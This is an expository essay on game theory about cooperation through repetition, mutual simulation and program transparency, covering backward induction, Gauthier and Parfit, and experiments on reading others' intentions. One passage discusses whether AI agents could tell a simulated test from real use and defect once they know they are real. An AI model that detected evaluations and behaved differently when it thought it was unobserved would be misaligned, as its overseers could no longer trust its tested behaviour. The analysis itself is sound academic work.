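Suppose Column uses grim trigger, Row has seen only cooperation, and the device grants each attempt with probability p. Row is real with probability 1 − p, and then defecting earns her 5 instead of 3. With probability p she is a copy. In that case the players above her see the defection and defect too, so the real Row gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperating is at least as good when

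3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, or p ≥ 1/2.

This is the threshold already found for δ and for d. Here p is both the chance of another round and the chance that someone is watching. At a refusal rate of 1 percent, defecting gains Row 0.02 points on average and loses her 1.98.

The calculation assumes that a simulated Row cares about the real Row's payoff. If each copy cared only about the payoff in her own encounter, she would defect, because the Column she faces acts at the same moment and cannot respond. Kovarik and colleagues think the assumption is natural for AI agents, whose designers usually want results in the real world. They contrast it with a case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone tries to control Dr. Evil by threatening to torture his simulated duplicates. The threat works only if Dr. Evil cares what happens to him inside a simulation.

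### The proof

Kovarik and colleagues prove their equivalence for any game, with any number of players. The proof uses an intermediate repeated game in which only the last round counts toward the players' payoffs, and the players do not know which round will be the last.

A lemma connects this game to the ordinary repeated game, in which every round has a payoff. The table shows the first three rounds when the chance of another round, δ, is 0.9. Multiplying the ordinary game's weights by 1 − δ, or 0.1, puts both games on the same scale.

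| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the round takes place | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Its weight if every round pays | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| Chance that it is the last round | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 |

The last two rows are equal in every round, so any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

The other lemma connects the intermediate game to recursive joint simulation. The innermost players have seen nothing, like players in the first round, and the pair above them have seen one encounter, like players in the second. The real players have seen every earlier encounter, like players in the last round, and only their actions determine the payoffs. In a repeated game, chance decides after each round whether there will be another, whereas the device fixes the number of levels before anyone acts. This difference does not affect what a player should do,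 because no player learns the number in advance.

The intermediate game and recursive joint simulation match exactly, since the same strategies produce each sequence of actions with the same probability in both. They match the ordinary repeated game only on average, because its players collect a payoff every round, while the real players in recursive joint simulation collect just one.

The folk theorem carries over, and so do its unequal outcomes. Row can threaten grim trigger to make Column accept exploitation whenever the number of encounters they have watched is divisible by 10. With a refusal rate of 1 percent, this happens in about one run in ten, and the expected payoffs are about 3.2 points for Row and about 2.7 for Column.

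### What a player should believe from the inside

Row calculated that she was real with probability 1 − p. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own place in the world. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. Some philosophers think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and others think 1/3.

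The dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem arises because Beauty cannot tell two wakings in the same experiment apart. A player in recursive joint simulation does not have this problem when she chooses her action, because she knows how many encounters she has watched, and any run contains at most one pair who have watched exactly that many. The dispute would return if the players had to consent to each simulation before it started, because they would not yet know how many levels lay below them.

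Kovarik and colleagues prove that a player should give probability pⁿ(1 − p) to being n levels away from reality. If the refusal rate, 1 − p, is 1 percent, she should give 1 percent to being real and 0.99 percent to being one level away. The number of encounters she has watched does not change these probabilities. A player in a repeated game gives the same probability to there being exactly n further rounds, so the two players discount later consequences in the same way.

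One method of assigning such probabilities, generalised single halfing, gives a different answer. It divides the probability of each possible history equally among the moments in it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an ordinary repeated game lasts one round or two. The first round gets 1/2 from the short history and 1/4 from the long one, so a player in the first round should think a second round 1/3 likely. Kovarik and colleagues consider this unnatural. Since the method gives strange answers about ordinary repetition too, it is poor evidence that simulation differs from repetition.

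### Telling a simulation from reality

If real players could recognise that they were real, they would defect, as they do after a single simulation. Kovarik and colleagues consider two reasons to think players could always tell.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and that a simulation can in principle supply the same stream. They are answering the objection that a simulation cannot be conscious, so an agent that can tell it is conscious would know it is not simulated. Even if a conscious, human-level AI could always tell a simulation from reality, simpler agents could not. Developers already test such agents in simulated settings that the agents cannot distinguish from real use.

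The practical objection is harder to answer. A capable agent might discover that it is in a simulation by picking an experiment at random and finding that the simulated result is wrong. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this could not happen. Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does too. They authorise a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs a number. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output. If her computer is secure, neither program can detect whether its output will lead to a real donation.

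If the agents instead had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply as an agent has more contact with the world. The argument is therefore weakest for agents that negotiate contracts or manage businesses, because they have a great deal of such contact, and these are the agents whose cooperation would matter most.

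### Where the equivalence stops

A limited budget for simulations turns the infinitely repeated game into a finitely repeated one. Suppose the device can run at most three simulations and grants each attempt to simulate with probability 0.8 until it reaches that limit. The equivalent repeated game has four rounds, with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Players who have watched three simulated encounters know that they themselves are real, so they defect, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation then unravels from the last round back to the first. Granting every attempt until the budget runs out does not help, because the weights become 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the original game.

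A large budget has the same problem if the players know its size. With a refusal rate of 1 percent and a limit of 1,000 simulations, only about one run in 23,000 reaches the limit, but perfectly rational players would still defect throughout. Cooperation remains possible if the budget is unlimited or if the players are uncertain of its size.

CliqueBot's rule has no counterpart in recursive joint simulation, because the device reveals nothing about the text of the other player's code. DupocBot does not fit either, because it never runs its opponent and its proof search involves no chance of a further round that could correspond to δ.

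In a program game the players are the programs' owners, whereas in recursive joint simulation they are the agents themselves. An agent who sees a defection in simulation must still decide whether to punish it, as in a repeated game. The equivalence between recursive joint simulation and repeated games therefore covers transparency about how players behave, but not the commitment that a fixed program provides.

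### Programs that simulate each other separately

Programs can observe each other's behaviour without a shared device. Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and copies that program's move. Two such programs run each other in turn until one cooperates outright, and each earlier run then copies that cooperation. The outright cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's opening move, and the copying to its later moves. The thresholds correspond too. If Row submits a program that occasionally defects, she gains 2 points each time. Column's program runs hers separately, so its copied defections mostly fall on occasions when Row's program cooperates, and she loses 3 points each time. Row doesn't gain from occasional defection if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, so 1 − ε must be at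 least 2/3, which is tit-for-tat's threshold for δ. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) objects that the chain takes about 1/ε runs on average, so a smaller ε means more wasted computation, which a proof of mutual cooperation avoids. Oesterheld replies that software could recognise the pattern and skip most of the runs.

This program responds to only one earlier move, so it cannot use grim trigger. With more than two players, it may also never finish. If each of three programs runs both of the others, the number of runs roughly doubles at every level. Cooper and colleagues show that with ε at 1 percent, the programs have about a 1 percent chance of ever finishing.

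Their own programs avoid this by fixing the depth first. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers, and its time step is how many come before the first one below ε. At step zero it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs at every earlier step by removing numbers from the start of the sequence it passes to them. Each run is at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process ends. The program also has access to the whole history, like a player in a repeated game.

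If all the programs receive the same random sequence, they agree on the time step. For this case, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for any number of players. They describe these programs as roughly a decentralised version of recursive joint simulation. The owners could create the shared sequence themselves by combining random numbers from each program, as in Kalai and colleagues' lottery. But a random number of finite length allows only finitely many time steps, so a program that could work out that it had reached the last step would defect.

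### What they can reach without shared randomness

When each program draws its own random numbers, a punishment may not fall in the same play as the defection that provoked it. Suppose the target is that Column always cooperates and Row cooperates 40 percent of the time, which gives Row 4.2 and Column 1.2. When Column's program occasionally defects, he expects 2.6, a gain of 1.4. Row's program runs his with different random numbers, so it sometimes punishes him when he is cooperating, which lowers his payoff by 1.2. It cannot punish him more often than he defects, so he gains by defecting. With shared randomness, Row would defect whenever Column did, and Column would get 1 instead of 1.2.

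Under Cooper and colleagues' conditions, their programs therefore cannot sustain this outcome without shared randomness, although repetition and Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Their programs can still sustain steady cooperation at (3, 3) without it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that shared randomness is unnecessary when every player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 have this form, since defecting always gains 1 and the other player's cooperation is always worth 3.

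Other simulating programs can sometimes do better. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money if that run returns the $4. If player 2's program kept everything a quarter of the time, she would average $2.25, more than the $2 she would get by always returning the $4. If player 1's program instead runs hers twice and sends the money only if both runs return the $4, her average falls to about $1.69, less than she would get by always returning it. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns the $4. That program never runs anyone else's, so player 1 can sample it repeatedly without starting an endless chain.

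But no simulating program can match Tennenholtz's folk theorem without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Defecting in return doesn't hurt pirate 1 or 2, because the first two defectors in numerical order each get 14. So the only way to punish either of them is for both of the other pirates to hire lawyers.

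Every simulating program runs its nested simulations to a random depth, and it can detect only defections that begin at a smaller depth than its own. Suppose pirate 1's program has a depth of at least t with probability at least 3/4, and defects whenever it does. She gains 4 if she escapes punishment and loses 1 if the others hire lawyers. Let x be the probability that pirate 2's depth is greater than t. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, deterring pirate 1 requires 4 × 3/4 × (1 − x) ≤ x, so x must be at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 can defect at depths above t, and by the same reasoning pirate 1 must go deeper still at least 3/4 of the time. Repeating the argument raises the required depth without limit, which is impossible for programs that finish.

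The result excludes programs that punish by not finishing. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs the remaining simulating programs can reach. Tennenholtz's programs give each pirate 10 without any shared randomness, because both of the other programs can read a changed text in the play where it matters.

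## Interactions that are truly final

A player who knows that nobody will respond to her action has no reason to cooperate. A known limit on the number of simulations therefore prevents cooperation in recursive joint simulation, and a known last round does the same in a repeated game. Programs that can inspect each other can cooperate even when they meet only once, so repetition and transparency differ most in the final interaction.

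### Backward induction

Suppose Row and Column will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times, and both know it. They add up their payoffs, so steady cooperation would give each 300 points and constant defection 100. Nobody can respond to what happens in round 100, so each defects then, whatever has happened before. In round 99, both know the other will defect in round 100 in any case, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1.

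Game theorists call this backward induction. In *Backward Induction for Repeated Games*, Hedges (2018) describes it as essentially counterfactual reasoning, because a player has to work out what would follow from each move she might make. Theorists dispute how much the players must assume about each other's rationality for this reasoning to work.

A second argument avoids that dispute. If either player might cooperate in a Nash equilibrium of the 100-round game, there must be a last round in which this could happen. A player who might cooperate in that round could gain at least 1 point by defecting instead, and would lose nothing afterwards because both players defect in every later round. So neither player ever cooperates in equilibrium. If each round instead had a 99 percent chance of leading to another, the game would still last 100 rounds on average, but δ would be 0.99 and grim trigger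 would easily sustain cooperation.

Flood and Dresher's two players knew they would play 100 rounds. Skyrms reports that they both cooperated in 60 rounds and reached the equilibrium outcome in only 14. Nash commented that a pair of trigger strategies is "very nearly" an equilibrium of such a game, and that 100 rounds are too many for anyone to reason backwards through. He expected cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

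### Attempts to rescue a known end

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) drops the assumption that the players are certain of each other's rationality. In its main model, Column thinks there is a small chance, q, that Row can only play tit-for-tat. If a rational Row defects while Column is cooperating, she reveals that she is rational, and both then defect until the end. So she has reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat, and Column has reason to cooperate with her. If he cooperates until she first defects, he risks 1 point for a chance q of gaining 2 points in every remaining round. If q is 1/10, the risk is worth taking with as few as five rounds left.

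Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that depends on q, the probability that Row is a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs and q at 1/10, a rational Row plays exactly like tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. Nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain, unless another equilibrium would be better for the players. This covers the first 37 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 937 of a 1,000-round game. With q at 1/100, the limit rises from 63 rounds to 603, so the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation in a 100-round game, although Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are not tight.

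The doubt that sustains cooperation can be indirect. Suppose Column knows that Row is rational, but Row is not sure that Column knows this. She imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits too. But not every doubt leads to cooperation. If Column suspects that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, while both know that Column does not, they defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, they may cooperate, but constant defection is still possible.

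Another approach limits the players' memory. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman kept the players fully rational and certain about each other but limited the complexity of their strategies. His *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action determine its next state.

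Grim trigger needs only two states. Suppose Column uses it and Row's automaton may have at most 99 states. If Row's automaton has not defected by round 99, it must then return to a state it has already been in and repeat the same cycle, so it cannot defect for the first time in round 100. Defecting first in round 99 gains Row 2 points in that round but loses her 2 in round 100, and defecting earlier leaves her worse off. Two players who both use grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium and cooperate in all 100 rounds.

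A limit of 99 states would be unrealistically low for a computer, which can count to a million with 20 binary digits. But the limit can be much looser. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, very long games can have equilibria close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax. This holds even if both players have more states than there are rounds, as long as one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. Skyrms notes another weakness, that the cooperative equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. A player who recalculated in round 100 would see that she was in a one-shot dilemma and defect.

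The economist Roy Radner formalized Nash's remark that trigger strategies are nearly an equilibrium. He supposed that players accept any strategy whose average payoff is within a small amount, ε, of the best available. Against grim trigger, the best reply in a 100-round game is to defect only in the last round, which earns 302 points instead of 300. That is a gain of 0.02 a round, so players can cooperate throughout if ε is at least 0.02. If they instead apply ε at each point to the average payoff over the remaining rounds, cooperation has to stop before the end. With ε at 0.1, they can cooperate for 81 rounds, because gaining 2 points over the last 20 rounds averages 0.1 a round. Skyrms observes that people have different tolerances, and that a social arrangement based on too large an ε would tend to be unstable.

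Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation can also survive a known end if the game has several equilibria with sufficiently different payoffs. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. But suppose each player can also sue. If both sue, each gets −2. If only one sues, she gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suing is the best reply to being sued, so mutual lawsuits are a second equilibrium. The players can agree to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, but to sue each other in the last round if anyone has defected early. A player who defects early then gains 2 points but loses at least 3. The threat is credible because each player expects the other to sue.

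In the doubt and lawsuit arguments, a rational player still defects in round 100. Cooperation lasts to the end only if the players cannot keep track of the rounds or do not care about a small loss.

### How people play against a known end

Experiments gave seemingly conflicting evidence on whether people learn backward induction. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that players defected earlier as they gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found that they defected later. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and judged it a good predictor.

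Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed data from five earlier experiments and ran a larger one of their own. New York University students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a newly drawn partner for each game. In both versions of the game, each player got 51 if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the easy version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the hard version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

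To predict who would cooperate, Embrey and colleagues imagined a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection. They calculated the lowest probability she could give to her partner using grim trigger and still do better by using it herself. In the 100-round game with the standard payoffs, that probability is only 1 in 197. The table shows this probability for each of their four games, along with how often people cooperated.

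| Game | Required chance of grim trigger | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game had the same required chance. First-round cooperation in the two games did not differ significantly, although backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer one. They conclude that people cooperate more in longer games because cooperation is worth more there. The usual explanation, that people cannot think through so many steps, would predict a difference between the two games.

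With experience, people came to use threshold strategies, cooperating until a chosen round or until their partner defected, and defecting from then on. In the easy eight-round game, 57 percent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 89 percent in the last. Learning this pattern reduced early defections. But if a partner will defect from round 8, the best reply is to defect from round 7, and among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier every ten games. The first change raised average cooperation and the second lowered it, which explains why earlier experiments disagreed. Overall cooperation in this game rose from 48 percent in the first game to 61 percent in the eighth, then fell to 52 percent by the thirtieth.

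Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games to predict how play would change with more experience. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent after many games, though it was still falling. In the other versions it soon dropped below 10 percent. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had found a similar pattern in evolutionary simulations, where cooperation could flourish for long periods before dying out.

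Cooperation unravels slowly, which helps sustain it in the early rounds but does almost nothing for the last one, where only 3 or 4 percent of experienced players cooperated. Players might defect at the end because they expect their partners to, even if they would like to reciprocate. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments that were designed to separate these motives and found that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons.

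### An exceptional temptation

A relationship can also break down in the middle, if one round offers an unusually large reward for defecting. Suppose that in one round Row would get 101 by defecting on Column, instead of the usual 5. She would gain 98 at once and lose 2 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 98, or δ ≥ 0.98.

When the temptation payoff is 5, cooperation is worthwhile for Row if she expects at least two meetings on average, counting the current one. When the temptation is 101, she must expect at least 50. At δ = 0.9, defecting gains her 98 now and loses her only 18 in later rounds, so she defects just as she would in a last round. A bookkeeper who has handled small sums honestly for years may face such a round on the day she gets access to the whole account.

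If both players know when the exceptional round will come, they can agree to defect in that round and then go back to cooperating. This requires only slightly more patience than usual (δ of at least about 0.62 instead of 0.5), because a player who defects in the round before it is not punished until two rounds later. But if they expect defection in the exceptional round to end their cooperation for good, that round is effectively the last one, and cooperation unravels backwards from it.

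Imperfect inspection is just as vulnerable to a large temptation. A defector gets 101 if inspection misses her and 1 if it catches her, so the detection probability, d, must also be at least 0.98 to deter defection. An inspection that misses one defector in ten is more than enough for the ordinary payoffs but far too weak here. The size of the temptation stops mattering only when inspection never fails.

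### Programs in the last round

DupocBot is a program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, and two DupocBots cooperate even when δ is 0. Suppose Row and Column know they will play 100 rounds, and each submits a new program before every round. They can both submit DupocBots in the last round as readily as in the first, so cooperation does not unravel backward from the last round.

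Letting players inspect each other's programs in the last round alone can support cooperation in all the earlier rounds. Two DupocBots are in equilibrium, and so are two programs that always defect, so the last round can end with 3 points each or 1 each. In a 100-round game, the players can cooperate for 99 rounds, then submit DupocBots if nobody has defected and programs that always defect if somebody has. If Row defected in round 99, she would gain 2 points in that round and lose 2 in round 100. If she defected earlier, she would lose more. The threat is therefore just enough to deter defection if neither player discounts the future, and it works for the same reason as the threat of lawsuits.

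### Whether programs only move the decision

Critics can reply that a program game still has a final decision, made when the owners submit their programs. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, raises a related objection to constrained maximisation, Gauthier's term for a disposition to cooperate with others who share it. He argues that the possible ways of making sense of it, one of which is to change the game, either collapse into ordinary game theory or conflict with the theory's basic assumptions.

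Tennenholtz's programs change the game, because the equilibrium they reach is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The theorems still hold, but they apply only to players who can see each other's choice of program and cannot change their own afterwards.

Neither condition is enough alone. If the programs were binding but nobody could read them, Row's choice could not affect what Column's program did, and she would do best to submit one that defects. If the programs were readable but not binding, Row could swap hers after the inspection, which would put her back in a final interaction.

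### Parfit and Gauthier

Gauthier wanted people to cooperate without binding themselves, so he had to show that keeping an agreement is rational even when breaking it would benefit the person more. He proposed that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the person to have. Others will deal only with people they can see are trustworthy, so he inferred that being trustworthy is good for a person and that keeping the agreement is therefore rational.

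Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the inference. He imagines being on a desert island with another person, where each can see the other's dispositions. The other person threatens to set off a bomb whenever Parfit disobeys, so to avoid becoming a slave, Parfit sensibly makes himself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it would be rational for Parfit to refuse and die.

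Gauthier at first accepted this. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better, and the fatal threat removes that reason. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring an earlier threat had saved his life. Acquiring the disposition had then been good for him overall, so the revised view again implies that it is rational for him to die for a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

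Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must be good for the person at the time of acting. That would deal with the coconut example, but he would lose his defence of promises. As MacIntosh also argued, Row would do better to drop the disposition once it has secured Column's cooperation. In a final interaction she has no reason to keep it, unless she is negotiating another agreement at the same time.

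Parfit's other main example adapts a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit answered that the robber may have seen the man take the drug and know what it does, in which case burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational, because it results from a useful state.

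Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that someone who accepts a policy of retaliation cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy needs only the intention to retaliate, and that the retaliation itself is an unwelcome side effect. He also denies that people could show Gauthier's view to be true by showing that believing it would benefit them. Gauthier himself accepted that if a demon rewarded false beliefs about rationality, it would be rational to hold them even though they were false.

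Parfit seems right that an act can be irrational even when it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. The coconut case is hard to answer, and each of Gauthier's repairs either remains open to a version of it or gives up the promises he set out to defend. But program games require only that acquiring the disposition can be rational, which Parfit grants.

### Delegating to fixed code

An owner who submits a DupocBot makes one choice, and it is rational by Parfit's own standard, since she can expect 3 points instead of 1. After that she has nothing to reconsider. The drug in Schelling's case works the same way. The robber can see that the man has taken it, and the man cannot reverse its effects while the robber is there.

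Fixed code can also go wrong in the way the disposition to ignore threats did, since a program that punishes with sabotage will do so even when a mismatch is accidental. DupocBot is safer to be stuck with, because its owner never gets a payoff below 1.

People cannot hand over a decision this completely, though the divorcing couple who hire flexible lawyers come close. Someone who lets software act for her can do so if she is unable to step in at the last moment. Suppose both owners submit DupocBots, but each has some chance of being able to override her program after the inspection, and defects whenever she can. If r is the probability that a program acts as written, each owner expects

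1 + 3r − r².

Each owner's expected payoff is 2.89 at r = 0.9, close to the payoff from full cooperation, and 2.25 at r = 0.5. If the owners can always step in, r is 0 and each gets 1, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

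## What each mechanism needs the players to know

Repetition requires players to see what others did, while transparency requires them to see how others will decide. Players can be wrong about either, and their mistakes leave them worse off even when everyone is honest.

### Mistakes about past actions

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat assume that each player sees the other's last move. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. Each firm sees only the market price, which drops if a member overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms hold back output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. For a fixed time they then produce as much as they would without the cartel, and afterwards they return to the agreement.

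A similar arrangement in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much errors lower the players' payoffs. Suppose the players never see each other's actions, but after each round both see the same signal, good or bad. The signal is bad one time in ten if both cooperated and nine times in ten if one defected. After a bad signal, both players defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. With δ at 0.9, a player who defects when both should cooperate gains 2 points at once and loses about 2.3 later on average, so neither has reason to defect. But players who follow this rule average only about 2.71 points a round instead of 3. If they defected forever after the first bad signal, they would average about 2.05.

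Neither player defects in this equilibrium, so both know that every bad signal is a false alarm. They still have to punish bad signals, because otherwise a player could defect without consequence.

Players cannot avoid this loss by being more patient. Defecting gains 2 points and raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.9, so deterring it requires a punishment after each bad signal that takes at least 2/0.8, or 2.5, points from each player. A bad signal still follows one cooperative round in ten, so these punishments lower the average payoff by at least 0.25, to no more than 2.75. If the signal is bad only half the time after a defection, the maximum average falls to 2.5, and at δ = 0.9 each punishment has to last five rounds.

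The loss is this large because the signal does not reveal who defected, so the punishment hurts both players. If the signal identified the defector, the players could let the victim exploit the defector for a while. The pair would then lose 1 point a round, getting 5 between them instead of 6, compared with a loss of 4 under mutual defection.

Private impressions are harder to handle than a shared signal. Suppose Row thinks she saw Column defect, and Column doesn't know this. If she believes that he is following the agreed strategy, her impression is probably mistaken, and retaliating would start a cycle of retaliation. She would rather let it pass, but then Column can defect without fear of punishment. Theorists have found equilibria for such games, but Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, object that these rely on "elaborately calibrated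 indifference", which real players would find hard to manage. Simpler strategies are only approximate equilibria, because a player who knows that the other has an excellent impression of her can defect once at little risk.

### How well people read each other

People have to judge how a stranger will decide from the stranger's words, face and voice. Binmore calls the idea that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions, for instance through involuntary expressions, the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He finds it in Gauthier and in the economist Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason*, and says that Charles Darwin had already considered it at length and rejected it. The natural objection is that if a visible sign of honesty earned cooperation, someone who could fake it would get 5 where an honest person gets 3. Binmore adds that one need only "open a newspaper to read innumerable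 accounts of successful deceit".

Newspaper stories about swindles show that people often misread each other, but we can't use them to work out how often. Nobody reports the swindles that failed because the victim saw through them, and the most successful ones are never discovered. To measure how well people read each other, experimenters have to record correct guesses as well as wrong ones.

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers could predict each other's cooperation after a conversation. According to *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016), 99 people who had not met before talked in groups of three for half an hour. They knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, so anyone planning to defect had reason to appear cooperative. Each then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance.

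Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments, and players' predictions were better than chance in two of them. Combining all three with the original and two replications by other researchers, they estimated that the odds of a player predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was in fact going to cooperate (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). At that ratio, a player who predicts cooperation from half of all defectors would predict it from about 69 percent of cooperators. The six experiments gave quite different results, so the average is a rough guide. Other work they cite suggests that people predict less well when they watch recordings or when the people they are judging haven't been told that a game will follow.

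Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that people can even do worse than chance at picking out cooperators. Their subjects first played five games against unidentified partners, which showed how inclined each was to cooperate. They then chose partners from people they could see but not talk to. When they picked in turn, 56 and 62 percent of the people who had never cooperated were among the first half chosen in two series of experiments, compared with 19 and 21 percent of those who had cooperated more than twice.

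Myagkov and Orbell conclude that intending defectors were better at manipulating others than others were at reading them. This is a strong conclusion to draw from sessions in which the players did not speak, and Myagkov and Orbell admit that they do not know how the defectors did it. Only 13 people in one series and 14 in the other had cooperated more than twice. Choosers may also have preferred some visible trait that happened to go with defecting. Still, the results give no evidence that people can recognise a cooperator by sight, and the better predictions in the other experiments all followed a conversation.

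### How good recognition must be

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier treated people as translucent rather than transparent, able to read each other only imperfectly, and worked out how reliable their recognition must be. Let m be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, e the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind and is exploited, and r the share of constrained maximisers in the population. In all other meetings both players defect and get P.

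A constrained maximiser then expects P + rm(R − P) − (1 − r)e(P − S), because she sometimes gains from cooperation and sometimes suffers exploitation. A straightforward maximiser expects P + re(T − P). Being constrained is the better choice when

m/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P).

With the standard payoffs the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as they are exploited. The ratio must exceed 6.5 if they make up a tenth of the population, and 51.5 if they make up a hundredth. A few constrained maximisers among many straightforward ones therefore need almost flawless recognition.

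The experimental estimates fall well short of this. If people trust 69 percent of cooperators and half of defectors, two constrained maximisers both trust each other in about 47 percent of their meetings, while a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one in 50 percent of theirs. The ratio is about 0.94. With the odds ratio held at 2.19, making people more trusting or more suspicious would raise the ratio to about 1.01 at most. Since T is greater than R, the required ratio is above 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma. A short conversation between strangers could therefore support constrained maximisation only if they gained almost nothing by defecting. Old friends may do better, but Sparks and colleagues had too few acquainted pairs to tell.

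The formula also takes r as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case applies only to one person entering a population of simple rule-followers who are not choosing rationally. If everyone is choosing, r depends on what they choose. If m/e is 4, for example, being constrained is the better choice only when more than a fifth of the population are constrained, so a population could settle with everyone constrained or with no one constrained.

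Franssen also refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, which Gauthier's formula leaves out. Two honest players may misjudge each other separately, so one cooperates while the other defects. Suppose each wrongly takes an honest partner for a defector one time in ten, independently of the other's mistakes. Both cooperate 81 percent of the time, both defect 1 percent of the time, and each gets 5 in 9 percent of meetings and 0 in another 9 percent. An honest player's average is

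0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

A defector whom inspection catches with probability d has an expected payoff of 5 − 4d, so d must be at least about 0.53 to deter her. Without false alarms the threshold would be 0.5, so they hardly change it. They also reduce honest players' payoffs less than in the repeated game with the shared signal, where honest players got 2.71. A false alarm in that game made both players defect for two rounds, whereas here it usually makes one player defect once, and she gains part of what her partner loses.

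### Behaviour that inspection cannot see

An inspection can reveal a lot about a player without supporting any cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for a model in which each program receives only partial information about the other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action she wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, program games have the same outcomes as the original game.

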